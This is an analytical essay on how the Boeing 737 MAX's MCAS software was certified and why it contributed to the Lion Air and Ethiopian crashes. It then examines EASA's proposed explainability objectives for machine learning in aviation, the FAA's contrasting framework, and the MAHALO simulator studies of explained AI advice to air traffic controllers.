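The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is the most detailed official account of how the 737 MAX was certified. The review team came from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions. The report concentrates on the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which is software in the flight control computer.

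The MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changes how the aircraft pitches at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). A small vane on each side of the aircraft measures this angle. If the reading passed a threshold while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. This made the control column feel heavier as the pilot pulled back, as certification rules require. In normal service, MCAS would operate only in unusual manoeuvres, such as a tight turn at high speed or a slow approach to a stall.

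Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds. During flight tests, the company extended it to low speeds, at which the stabiliser has to move further for the same effect. According to the FAA (2022), one command could now move the stabiliser by as much as 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, which takes a little over nine seconds. MCAS used only one of the two vanes, and it could repeat its command as long as that vane's reading stayed high. With a faulty vane, the sequence was as follows:

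1. MCAS pushes the nose down for up to nine seconds.
2. The pilot presses the electric trim switch on the control wheel, which overrides MCAS and moves the stabiliser back.
3. The pilot releases the switch.
4. Five seconds later, MCAS pushes the nose down again.

A pilot who reversed the full movement every time could keep flying. But if a pilot only tapped the switch after the first command, at low speed the second command could leave the stabiliser nearly 5 degrees from where it started, about 25 seconds after the trouble began. After several such commands, the stabiliser overpowered the elevators, as at Nagoya, and the FAA found that the crew could not hold the nose up with the elevators alone.

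### What manuals and displays left out

Boeing removed the description of MCAS from its draft operating manual for crews in early 2016, at about the time it extended the function to low speeds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no formal process for specialists in certification, operations and human factors to agree to such a removal. As a result, the FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of MCAS and could not properly assess the need for training on it.

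Pilots also got little help from the cockpit, which had no label to show that MCAS was active. They could see the trim wheels turning beside their seats, but an older function, the Speed Trim System, also moved the stabiliser during manual flight, so a turning wheel did not necessarily mean trouble. Boeing had intended every MAX to show the alert "AOA DISAGREE" when the two vanes differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. On the aircraft it delivered, the alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge. Even with the alert, the crew would have had to work out that a faulty vane could move the stabiliser.

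### The four-second assumption

Boeing relied on pilots to stop MCAS if it activated wrongly. Its estimate of how quickly they would do so came from FAA guidance for test flights, in which a test pilot often allows one second to recognise a fault and waits three more before reacting. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to treat this as a prediction about airline pilots. For MCAS, the calculation was:

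0.27 degrees per second × 4 seconds = 1.08 degrees

Boeing judged that a pilot could easily overcome a movement of this size. It also assumed that pilots would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column, so the aircraft would be back in trim before each new command. Boeing therefore concluded that repeated false activations were no worse than a single one.

The review team found no study that supported the timings. The three-second figure goes back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A test pilot also knows which fault is coming. The team cites a 2013 NASA experiment in which working airline pilots took substantially longer to respond to abnormal events than the guidance assumes, even when they expected the event. That experiment is stronger evidence about airline cockpits than the FAA's studies of general aviation pilots, some of whom took minutes to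 recognise and respond to a malfunction.

The safety analysis also treated false activation too much in isolation. Boeing had already analysed the loss of one vane combined with a false reading from the other and classed that combination as catastrophic, so it did not reanalyse the case of a single false reading after adding MCAS. It also stopped updating the system's safety assessment two revisions before the version that entered service, when the software had only the high-speed values.

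### What the crews faced

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A workshop had miscalibrated one of the aircraft's angle-of-attack vanes during an earlier repair. The false reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and corrupted the airspeed and altitude displays. The Indonesian investigators reported that the captain trimmed the nose back up more than twenty times as MCAS pushed it down. He then handed control to the first officer, whose shorter inputs did not fully counter MCAS's nose-down trim.

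Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. This crew recognised that the stabiliser was moving wrongly and used the cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim and so stop MCAS. But the aircraft was still badly out of trim and flying fast. The pilots could now move the stabiliser only with a hand-operated wheel, which becomes harder to turn as speed and mistrim increase, and they could not move it enough. They reconnected the electric trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

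The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, took part in both inquiries. Its chairman at the time, Robert Sumwalt, said that Boeing and the FAA had misjudged how the crews would respond. The NTSB's safety recommendation report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), covers the effect of multiple alerts on pilots, which the four-second calculation had left out.

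According to Molloy (2019), the Indonesian final report on Lion Air Flight 610 listed nine contributing factors, including design flaws, inadequate training and poor maintenance (see also Los Angeles Times, 2019). American and French investigators later objected that the Ethiopian report contained too little about the crew's performance. Pilots, mechanics and airlines thus had some part in these accidents, but the investigators did not find that the crews' mistakes made the original design acceptable.

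### Whether the rule applied to the MAX

The FAA includes section 25.1302 in the 737 MAX's certification basis, the list of rules the design had to meet. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the official data sheet recorded no exceptions to the section, so on paper it covered the whole aircraft. Boeing had applied for the certificate in June 2012, a year before the American rule took effect, so it had probably chosen to comply.

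The review team found that Boeing and the FAA applied the rule only partially. Boeing did not identify MCAS as a system that had to comply, and nobody assessed it against the rule or designed human-factors tests for it. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already had a version, so the procedure, which gives most attention to novel features, missed it. The review team considered MCAS new because the MAX version differed from the tanker's in important ways.

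The guidance may also have made the omission easier, because it exempts systems that run automatically with little or no human interaction from clause (c). One example is the yaw damper, which steadies an aircraft's side-to-side motion. MCAS also ran automatically. It isn't clear whether anyone at Boeing relied on this exemption, and the argument for applying it to MCAS would have been weak, since the safety case depended on pilots intervening. The exemption also covers only clause (c).

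An assessment of a false activation could have raised these problems:

| Clause | What the crew needed | What the aircraft provided |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Necessary information | A sign that a faulty vane was moving the stabiliser | No MCAS label, and often no "AOA DISAGREE" alert |
| (b) Effects of the crew's actions | Knowledge that releasing the trim switch allowed another command | No indication of this |
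| (c) Predictable behaviour | A way to anticipate the next command | Repeated commands from a function missing from the manual |
| (c) Intervention | Enough control to recover | A stabiliser that could overpower the elevators |
| (d) Managing errors | A way back after using the cutout switches too early | A hand wheel that could be too heavy to turn |

This exercise benefits from hindsight, and a careless assessor could have passed MCAS on every row by assuming that pilots would respond within four seconds. A trial in which ordinary airline crews faced all the false warnings would have been much harder to pass.

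### What changed afterwards

Nine days after the Lion Air accident, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for stopping unwanted stabiliser movement to the flight manual. After the second accident, it grounded the 737 MAX. In November 2020, it replaced the first order with *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), which required new flight-control software.

The new software compares the readings from both vanes and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It lets MCAS activate only once for each real episode of high angle of attack. It also limits how far the stabiliser can move, so that pilots can still control the aircraft with the column. The FAA required that safety after a stabiliser failure no longer depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Boeing also made the "AOA DISAGREE" alert work on every MAX, and the FAA added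 MCAS to pilot training.

This time, Boeing and the FAA tested the design under 25.1302. Four airline crews flew realistic scenarios in a simulator without being told which actions to perform. Each crew faced at least four of seven failures, including a vane that sheared off during take-off. Eight pilots are too few to show how the slowest pilots in the world would react, but this matters less because the design no longer depends on a fast reaction.

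Congress changed the certification process in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* links the reforms to concerns about how the FAA delegated work to manufacturers and about assumptions of how pilots react in emergencies. The law requires manufacturers to give the FAA the design details, intended functions and failure modes of any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. Such systems would clearly include MCAS. The law also required the FAA to write rules under which safety assessments of significant design changes account for realistic pilot response times.

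The Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the FAA to speed up a revision of its main system-safety rule, 25.1309, that an advisory group had proposed in 2001. The FAA completed the revision in August 2024, but the revised rule does not set a response time in seconds. A working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) issued 15 recommendations on subjects including response times and the choice of representative pilots. The reforms changed what manufacturers must tell the regulator and how they should justify their assumptions, but the text of 25.1302, which entitles pilots to predictable behaviour, was the same in August 2026 as in 2013, according to the eCFR.

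Crew alerting took longer to settle. The MAX had an exception from parts of the modern alerting standard, which Boeing had justified partly by the aircraft's similarity to the previous 737. In a study for the FAA, described in AviationPros' *As Boeing Pushes for Exemption for MAX 10*, the research organisation MITRE concluded that the exception contributed to the accidents and to "Boeing's decision to limit the disclosure of MCAS". The 2020 law set a deadline for such exceptions, but Congress later let the remaining MAX versions keep theirs in return for two safety improvements. According to PolicyRisk's *FAA Still Making Boeing 737 MAX Jump Through Safety Hoops*, three years after the FAA certifies the 737-10, no MAX may fly without an additional, calculated source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

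### Disclosure or design

The Indonesian investigators' findings support the view that disclosure would have prevented the accidents. According to the Los Angeles Times, they found that the pilots were never told how to respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction. The Joint Authorities Technical Review likewise calls information about MCAS and its failures critical for pilots. A crew that knew about the five-second reset would have had a reason to trim fully and then use the cutout switches at once.

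Two flights make this view harder to accept in full. The day before the accident, another Lion Air crew met the same fault in the same aircraft. They had not heard of MCAS either, but they used the cutout switches and landed at their destination. The FAA concluded that an average crew could handle the failure. One flight was weak evidence for that, especially as a third pilot was in the cockpit, but it shows that pilots could survive the failure without an explanation of MCAS. The Ethiopian crew flew four months after the FAA had warned airlines and prescribed a procedure. They used part of that procedure and still lost control. Their accident does not prove that information was useless, because full disclosure would have included simulator practice, which might have taught them to trim before using the switches.

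The case against the design of MCAS is stronger. One faulty vane could trigger repeated commands powerful enough to overcome the elevators, and the crew then had to respond quickly and correctly amid false warnings. Knowing about MCAS would have improved a crew's chances, but they would have had no more time and the hand wheel would have been just as hard to turn. The FAA accepted this when it required Boeing to change the design so that safety no longer depended on quick action, instead of relying on training.

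Disclosure to certifiers might have achieved more than disclosure to pilots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing scattered the description of MCAS across the documents it submitted and did not make the function's inputs and limits clear. The review team believes that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a further analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator. Boeing could then have corrected the design before any airline pilot had to diagnose the problem in flight.

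## Europe's proposed explainability requirements for aviation AI

The flight-deck rule that Boeing and the FAA failed to apply to MCAS requires systems to behave in ways pilots can predict, but it does not require an explanation of how a system reaches its results. EASA, the European aviation regulator, believes that pilots and air traffic controllers will need such explanations from some machine-learning models. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, lists 19 explainability objectives (EXP-01 to EXP-19) for companies seeking approval of a system.

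The objectives are guidance, and EASA admits that current technology may not meet some of them. They already have some practical force because EASA applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that the ordinary rules do not cover. The agency is also turning the objectives into formal rules.

### The definition

EASA defines explainability as the "capability to provide the human with understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with appropriate detail and timing. An explanation is the information itself. An application would not meet this definition if its explanations were plausible but false, or if they reached the pilot too late to use.

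Development explainability is meant to help engineers, certifiers and investigators establish which inputs drive the output, detect bias and find the conditions in which a model performs badly. Operational explainability is for end users, and EASA lists its purposes as building trust, anticipating the system's behaviour and understanding its decisions. That list omits catching wrong outputs, although one of the operational objectives, EXP-12, covers it.

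### How the demand varies with the AI level

EASA classifies systems by how much authority they have. Issue 02 contains full guidance only for Levels 1 and 2, but it also outlines what Level 3 systems would need.

| Level | Who decides and acts | EASA's example | Explanation for the end user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The person, who gets better information | A display that points out nearby aircraft | Nothing beyond existing rules |
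| 1B | The person, with the system's advice | An assistant that proposes a diversion airport | Enough to support the decision |
| 2A | The system does some tasks under the person's oversight, in a fixed division of work | Automatic configuration of the aircraft for an approach | Feedback and reasons for what the system does |
| 2B | The system and the person pursue a shared goal and can redivide the work | A virtual co-pilot for an aircraft with one pilot | Enough to discuss and negotiate a plan |
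| 3A | The system, though a person can override it | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to know when to override |
| 3B | The system alone | A fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no end user |

At Level 1A, EASA expects the user's work to stay the same, so it considers the European version of the flight-deck rule sufficient for pilots. For controllers, EASA acknowledges that the main EU regulation on air traffic services contains no human-factors requirements for equipment design, and it refers designers to existing assessment methods. A Level 1A tool for controllers could therefore be subject to neither the new explainability objectives nor an equivalent of the flight-deck rule.

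The boundary between Levels 1A and 1B may also be hard to draw. A display that points out some aircraft and misses others can influence a pilot's decisions, because the pilot may stop searching where nothing is marked. An applicant who treats such a display as a small improvement to an existing instrument avoids the operational objectives. Boeing's engineers similarly did not regard MCAS as new.

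### What end users should get

Under **EXP-10**, the first operational objective, the applicant determines what explanation the user needs for each output that matters to the user's task. A recommended route would probably need an explanation, but a figure for remaining fuel might not.

**EXP-11** requires clear and unambiguous explanations. EASA suggests that an explanation meets this objective if users perceive it correctly, understand it in the context of their task and can carry out the action it is meant to support.

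**EXP-12** concerns relevance. The user should be able to judge from the explanation whether the system's decision or action is appropriate. EASA lists what an explanation might contain:

- the goal behind the decision
- the assumptions and context used in training
- the steps of reasoning, or the weight given to each factor
- the features of the situation that the system took into account
- any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk
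- the sources of the data

Sources matter because, for example, two pilots may be looking at weather information from different places without realising it.

This is probably the most useful operational objective, because it gives the explanation a purpose that an applicant can test. Pilots could fly simulator sessions in which some of the system's proposals are wrong, and the applicant could count how many of the wrong ones they reject. But EASA's suggested criteria are about the explanation's content, and an explanation could meet them all without helping pilots spot a bad proposal.

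Under **EXP-13**, the applicant should choose the level of detail according to the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and general trust in the system. Explanations should be short in an emergency and can be longer when the workload is low. EASA also suggests that users may accept less detail if they trust the system and want more if they don't. Giving trusting users less detail would save time, but pilots who trust a system too much have the greatest need for information that might make them doubt it.

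**EXP-14** would let users change the level of detail where it is adjustable. The designer could set a default, users could choose a setting beforehand, or the system could adapt to the situation. However, an adaptive display would have its own modes, and a pilot might take the absence of a caution as a sign that nothing was wrong when the display had only switched to its short form.

**EXP-15** covers the timing of explanations. EASA counts what users learn in training as "latent explainability", because they draw on it later to work out why the system did something. During operations, the system should announce an action in advance if it affects the flight. A system that can lower the landing gear, for instance, should alert the crew before doing so, because this changes the aircraft's performance. The system can provide information about long-term strategy while it is acting. In a time-critical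 situation, the explanation can wait until afterwards.

**EXP-16** lets users ask for an explanation or more detail. Designers can therefore keep the main display short, but a busy pilot may never ask for either.

**EXP-17** requires the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid, but EASA suggests no way of meeting this objective. This is a serious gap, because it is difficult to establish whether an explanation matches a model's calculation.

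The last two objectives concern the operational design domain. Under **EXP-18**, training and instructions should cover what users do when the system detects that it has left its domain or that its confidence is low. Under **EXP-19**, users should learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to take corrective action. Users can act on such warnings without following the model's reasoning, so warnings are easier to use under pressure than most explanations, but they work only if the system can detect the problem.

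### What engineers and investigators should get

That detection falls under the development objectives. EASA expects these to apply at every AI level, with the effort depending mainly on how critical the system is.

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 and EXP-02 | Identify everyone other than end users who needs explanations, and what they need |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document methods for explaining the model as a whole, its individual outputs, or both |
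| EXP-04 | Provide an indication of confidence in the output |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the operational design domain |
| EXP-06 and EXP-07 | Monitor whether outputs and confidence stay within their specified limits |
| EXP-08 and EXP-09 | Record the monitoring results and the data needed to explain the system's behaviour later |

EXP-05 covers the distribution of inputs as well as their range. Suppose developers trained a landing aid on crosswinds of up to 35 knots and visibility down to 300 metres. A 30-knot wind and visibility of 400 metres are each within range, but strong wind usually disperses fog, so the training data may contain almost no landings with both. A monitor that checks each input separately would not detect this unusual combination.

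For EXP-03, EASA cites methods from its work with the company Daedalean on neural networks that process images. Engineers can look for the inputs that activate part of a network most strongly, or map the areas of an image that most affected the output. EASA calls these methods illustrative and expects research to change them.

Airlines and other operators use the recordings under EXP-09 to monitor whether people are using the system safely, the manufacturer uses them to check whether it still behaves as expected, and investigators use them to reconstruct accidents. For investigators, the data should show the order of inputs and outputs and any breakdown in cooperation between the user and the system. This may require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation.

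Explainability does not replace testing. EASA considers explainability impractical without learning assurance, its term for systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process and to show that the model meets its requirements on new data.

### A worked example: the diversion assistant

EASA gives a diversion assistant as an example of Level 1B but does not specify a design. Such an assistant might use a machine-learning model to rank other airports when thunderstorms close an airliner's destination. The pilot chooses the airport and flies the aircraft, so the assistant has to show the ranking and the reasons for it together.

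Pilots would learn some of what they need in training. They would learn, for instance, that the model puts a safe landing with enough reserve fuel first and passengers' onward travel second, and that its developers had few examples of diversions in snow. They would also learn to ignore the ranking and plan the diversion in the usual way if the display shows that conditions are outside the model's domain.

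At 15:55, before the pilot decides, the display might show:

| Information on the display | Objective |
|---|---|
| 1. Easton, 31 minutes, 3.0 tonnes of fuel on landing<br>2. Northfield, 22 minutes, 3.4 tonnes<br>3. Westport, 38 minutes, 2.8 tonnes | EXP-11 |
| Northfield is nearer, but its forecast crosswind is 33 knots and the limit is 35 | EXP-12 |
| Weather reports: Easton 15:20, Northfield 15:50, Westport 15:50 | EXP-12 |
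| Confidence: medium, because Easton and Northfield score almost the same | EXP-04 |
| Conditions are within the tested range | EXP-05 and EXP-19 |
| A button for the full comparison | EXP-16 |

The times of the weather reports may be the most useful item. Easton's report is 35 minutes old, and thunderstorms move quickly, so a careful pilot would ask for a newer one. If the storm has reached Easton, the pilot can reject the proposal without knowing how the model calculated it.

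After the pilot chooses Easton, the display should keep reporting changes that affect the plan. It might show that visibility at Easton is falling and that Westport will stay within reach until 16:10. If the weather moves outside the domain, a warning should replace the ranking.

Later, the pilot can ask why Westport came third. The system should also record its inputs, the ranking, any warnings and the pilot's response. Without a record of what the screen showed, investigators might not be able to tell whether the pilot overlooked the age of Easton's report or never had the chance to see it.

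A subtler error could still go undetected. Perhaps most crews in the training data diverted to Easton because the airline has a maintenance base there, and the model learned to favour Easton. A post-hoc method might present the crosswind at Northfield as the main reason for the ranking. The explanation would be clear, brief and prompt, but wrong. The pilot would have little chance of noticing, so the applicant would have to find the error under EXP-17 or while looking for bias under EXP-02. The applicant could test for it by swapping the two airports' identities in the input, leaving the weather and distances unchanged, and seeing whether the ranking changes.

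The confidence rating would also be hard to check. Developers can compare a weather forecast with the weather that follows, but after a diversion to Easton nobody finds out how a landing at Northfield would have gone.

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes FOR-DEC AI, software that the company Kairós Aeroespacial is developing to help crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Kairós intends crews to be able to trace the software's reasoning, and leaves the decision to the pilot. FOR-DEC AI was one of ten finalists in a competition at EASA's AI conference in September 2026. Delegates chose the winners by vote, so a medal would not be evidence that the explanations work.

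### Why EASA would exclude the most critical uses

Aviation engineers give software and hardware an assurance level based on how much harm an error could cause. For aircraft, Level A is the most demanding and applies where an error could contribute to a catastrophic accident. At first, EASA would not accept machine-learning components trained by supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer, if they have any parts at Level A or B. For unsupervised learning, which uses examples without answers, it would accept only Level D. Similar limits apply in air traffic management.

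EASA's two reasons are that the industry has little experience of operating systems approved under this guidance, and that nobody has yet settled how an applicant could meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. One such objective concerns generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data. The methods for unsupervised learning are even less mature.

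Better explanations alone would therefore not lift the exclusion. It would almost certainly cover a learned function with as much power over the stabiliser as MCAS had, however well the display explained each movement. This seems right, because a pilot may not have time to use the explanation. At lower levels, EASA accepts that engineers may not be able to open the "black box" fully, and expects applicants to address the remaining risk in other ways.

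### From concept paper to rules

EASA is basing its rulemaking on the concept paper, according to the terms of reference in *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. The agency planned to write a general framework first, then adapt the rules for particular areas, such as aircraft design, flight operations and air traffic control.

EASA published the general framework on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers assistance (Level 1) and human-AI teaming (Level 2). In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article with comments on the proposal from EASA, pilots and companies, the agency calls operational explainability a key element that helps operators understand a system's limitations and intervene safely. The proposal keeps an initial limit on criticality. It also bars certified systems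 from learning in service, so manufacturers would have to train updates separately and introduce them through a controlled process.

*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, shows the agency moving over-reliance from its ethics assessment to human factors, and an objective on people's interaction with AI from ethics to explainability. Moving over-reliance could help in practice, since human-factors specialists can measure it in a simulator.

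A second proposal has to connect the framework to the existing rules for each area. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026, but it had not appeared by 10 September. Ryan reported on that date that consultation on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet replied to the comments.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June and invited comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3 and two more kinds of AI: reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge and logic. This should make symbolic AI's reasoning easier to trace. EASA had already noted in Issue 02 that aviation's safety standards were pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based methods.

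A blog post on the opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that Issue 03 keeps the division between operational and development explainability and adds a Level 0 for systems that process information in the background, without dealing directly with a user. For Level 3, it proposes oversight either by a remote person, who would step in when the system raises an alert, or by a separate automated system that would monitor for problems. The remote person may need the quickest explanation of all, because they would not have followed events before the alert. An automated overseer needs data it can check, and in that case only engineers and investigators would read explanations in the usual sense.

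Issue 03 would also slightly relax the treatment of critical systems. Issue 02 ruled out lowering the assurance level of parts inside a learned component. According to the blog post, an applicant could gain a one-level reduction by showing that a system makes operations safer overall, but not where a failure could be catastrophic.

### Objections from pilots and industry

The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) want stricter limits. They argue in *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* that a system should only present options, never a fixed outcome, and should show how it selected them and how confident it is in them. The example display would meet this demand, but a single recommended airport would not. Presenting options leaves the choice to the pilot, but this may not help much if pilots nearly always pick the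 first one.

ECA goes further in the Halldale article and warns against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical situations. This conflicts with Level 2, at which a system can select and carry out actions. EASA maintains that the user keeps full oversight and can override the system at any time. The dispute may not become urgent soon, because EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035, according to Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, in the same article.

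The pilots' groups also consider "black box" systems unsuitable for safety applications if nobody can understand or trace their inputs, processing and decisions. A strict reading would exclude most neural networks, even for minor functions. EASA relies instead on a defined domain, tests, monitoring and the limit on criticality. Its approach is easier to defend when the crew can detect a tool's errors by other means, as with a camera that helps pilots spot traffic, than when they have no independent check.

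The pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA have the better argument on trust. They object to regulators fostering trust in AI as a "branding exercise", and want users to trust a system only as much as it deserves. Issue 02 lists building trust among the purposes of explanations for end users, though it recognises that some explanations, such as a warning of a malfunction, will not increase trust. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) has since named both over-trust and under-trust as problems, and added that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

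Recording could also cause conflict. The pilots want investigators to be able to reconstruct what a system showed its user, which EXP-09 would support. But they oppose using operational data to prosecute or discipline individuals, or for commercial purposes without their consent. EASA designed the accident-recording provisions for official safety investigations, which do not assign blame, but that purpose does not determine who else might obtain the data.

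Industry's concerns are mostly about money. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports worries that the cost of compliance could slow development and affect competition. EASA replies in Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* that low-risk applications will be able to advance faster, with stronger safeguards reserved for critical ones. The same article reports that Boeing, Thales, CAE and Amazon were in the group that helped develop the proposal.

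### The FAA's approach

The FAA was also a member of that group, but its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) contains no separate requirement for explanations. The framework recommends using existing regulations where possible and applies the same principle to learned models as to other automation, that behaviour should be "predictable and unambiguous" from the pilot's perspective.

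The FAA classifies individual tasks instead of whole systems, because one aircraft may automate different tasks to different degrees.

| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot supervise? | Can the pilot do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes, in some conditions | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes, in all conditions | No | No |

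The categories roughly follow EASA's levels, but EASA and the FAA disagree about language. EASA writes about human-AI teaming and imagines a virtual co-pilot. The FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance treats AI as a tool and warns against personifying it. The 2025 framework repeats this warning and advises designers to avoid "teaming" and "assistant", because such words can mislead people about what a system can do. The FAA cites no experiment on this, but the concern is reasonable. A pilot may expect a "co-pilot" to speak up when something looks odd, which a learned model may not do outside its domain.

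Predictability is a demanding standard for a learned model. In the diversion example, a change of a few knots in the forecast wind could reverse the order of the top two airports, and few pilots could predict when this would happen. An applicant might reply that only the system's general behaviour has to be predictable, for example that it will always list airports within reach and never change the flight plan by itself.

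If the FAA accepted that argument, American pilots would still receive much of the information in the example. The flight-deck rule already requires that pilots have the information they need for a task, and a pilot choosing an airport needs fuel figures and current weather regardless of how the system produced the ranking. EASA's objectives would add information about the model itself, including its confidence, the limits of its training and a warning when it is operating outside its domain. They would also require the applicant to ensure that the stated reasons are valid.

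## Air traffic controllers and explained advice

Researchers have tested explained advice on working air traffic controllers in simulators, which provides some evidence on whether the explanations EASA wants for end users make a difference. Controllers suit such experiments because they make the same kind of decision many times a day, so researchers can compare a tool's advice with the controller's own earlier decisions. Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety Forum 2026 Report* (2026) describes AI as already supporting incident analysis, training and decision-making in aviation organisations.

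### Resolving a conflict

A controller in charge of high-altitude traffic normally has to keep aircraft at the same level at least five nautical miles apart. If two aircraft are on course to pass closer than that, the controller turns one of them or changes its level.

Suppose that two aircraft are each 40 nautical miles from the point where their paths cross at right angles, and both fly at 480 knots. They will collide in five minutes. If the controller turns one aircraft so that it passes behind the other, the gap at the closest point depends on the size of the turn:

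| Turn | Closest distance |
|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 4.9 nautical miles |
| 15 degrees | 7.4 nautical miles |
| 20 degrees | 9.8 nautical miles |

The first turn is slightly too small. The other two are safe, and the larger one leaves more room for error but takes the aircraft further off its route. If a machine-learning tool proposes 15 degrees, a controller who prefers a wide margin can accept the advice, add five degrees, choose a different manoeuvre or reject it.

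### The MAHALO experiments

The European Union funded a project called MAHALO to study how controllers respond to such advice. CORDIS, the EU's research database, records that the project investigated two properties of a tool. One was transparency, and the other was "strategic conformance", which means how closely the advice matches what the controller would have done anyway. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* names the four possible combinations:

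| | Controller does not understand why | Controller understands why |
|---|---|---|
| Advice differs from the controller's own solution | "Stupid AI" | "Peculiar AI" |
| Advice matches the controller's own solution | "Confusing AI" | "Perfect AI" |

The researchers expected explanations to help most in the top row, where the advice looks strange. But the project calls advice that matches the controller's habits "the right thing", which makes those habits the standard of correctness. The table leaves out advice that is well explained and familiar but wrong.

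Westin, Borst and colleagues report the main experiments in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Thirty-four controllers took part in Italy and Sweden, and the researchers analysed the results of 32 because the data for the other two were faulty. The controllers averaged about 21 years of experience in Italy and 17 in Sweden.

Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. The researchers then prepared three kinds of advice:

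- **Personal advice** followed the controller's own solutions. The researchers had planned to train a neural network for each person but had too little data, so they built these models by looking for consistent patterns in each controller's solutions.
- **Group advice** came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions, 720 for the Italian experiment and 1,296 for the Swedish one.
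- **Optimised advice** came from a reinforcement-learning model that ignored controllers' preferences. It tried to keep aircraft separated with as little deviation from their routes as possible.

Four to six weeks later, the same controllers returned and worked with the advice. The simplest display showed only a line for the proposed heading. The second added a diagram showing in red the headings that would lead to a conflict. The third also gave the reason for the advice in a short text, including how far apart it was meant to keep the aircraft. Controllers therefore learned the aim of the advice, but not how the model had calculated it.

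Each controller completed 18 short runs, covering two conflicts under all nine combinations of advice and display. Software did the routine work and issued one recommendation per run. The researchers recorded each controller's response, how long it took, and how far it changed the proposed separation. The controllers rated their agreement with the advice, its similarity to their own solution, how well they understood it, and their workload.

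The kind of advice often made a difference, but the differences were not consistent:

| Experiment | Advice that received the highest agreement ratings |
|---|---|
| Italy, first conflict | Optimised |
| Italy, second conflict | No clear overall difference |
| Sweden, first conflict | Personal and optimised, both ahead of group |
| Sweden, second conflict | Personal and group, both ahead of optimised |

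Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. The Swedish results support this, but in the first Italian conflict controllers preferred the optimised advice to advice from a model of themselves. The personal models may have been poor, because each was based on six solutions per conflict and most controllers did not always solve the same conflict the same way. The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy it came early and aimed for a gap of about seven nautical miles, while in Sweden it came late and aimed for more than ten.

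### More information, less agreement

The amount of information on the display had no significant overall effect on any measure. There was a slight, non-significant trend for controllers to respond worse to more transparent advice, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

The researchers' explanation is that a controller who can see the intended separation can also see that it differs from the one they prefer. To examine this, the researchers divided the controllers into those whose usual margins were close to the optimised advice and those whose margins were further from it. In the second Italian conflict, with the fullest display, the typical controller in the first group left the separation unchanged, while the typical controller in the second group changed it by 2.6 nautical miles.

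This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Each half contained only seven or nine people. The researchers report 11 significant results, but with seven measures, three displays and four sets of runs, there were 84 possible comparisons, and about four of those would look significant by chance at the 5% level.

If the explanation is right, less agreement was not a failure. Westin and colleagues point out that transparency ought to reduce acceptance of poor advice, and that it is better to help controllers make an informed decision than to get them to agree. None of the conditions in their experiment contained deliberately wrong advice, so a controller who changed a seven-mile gap to nine was expressing a preference rather than catching an error. The experiment therefore could not show whether the displays led to better-informed decisions.

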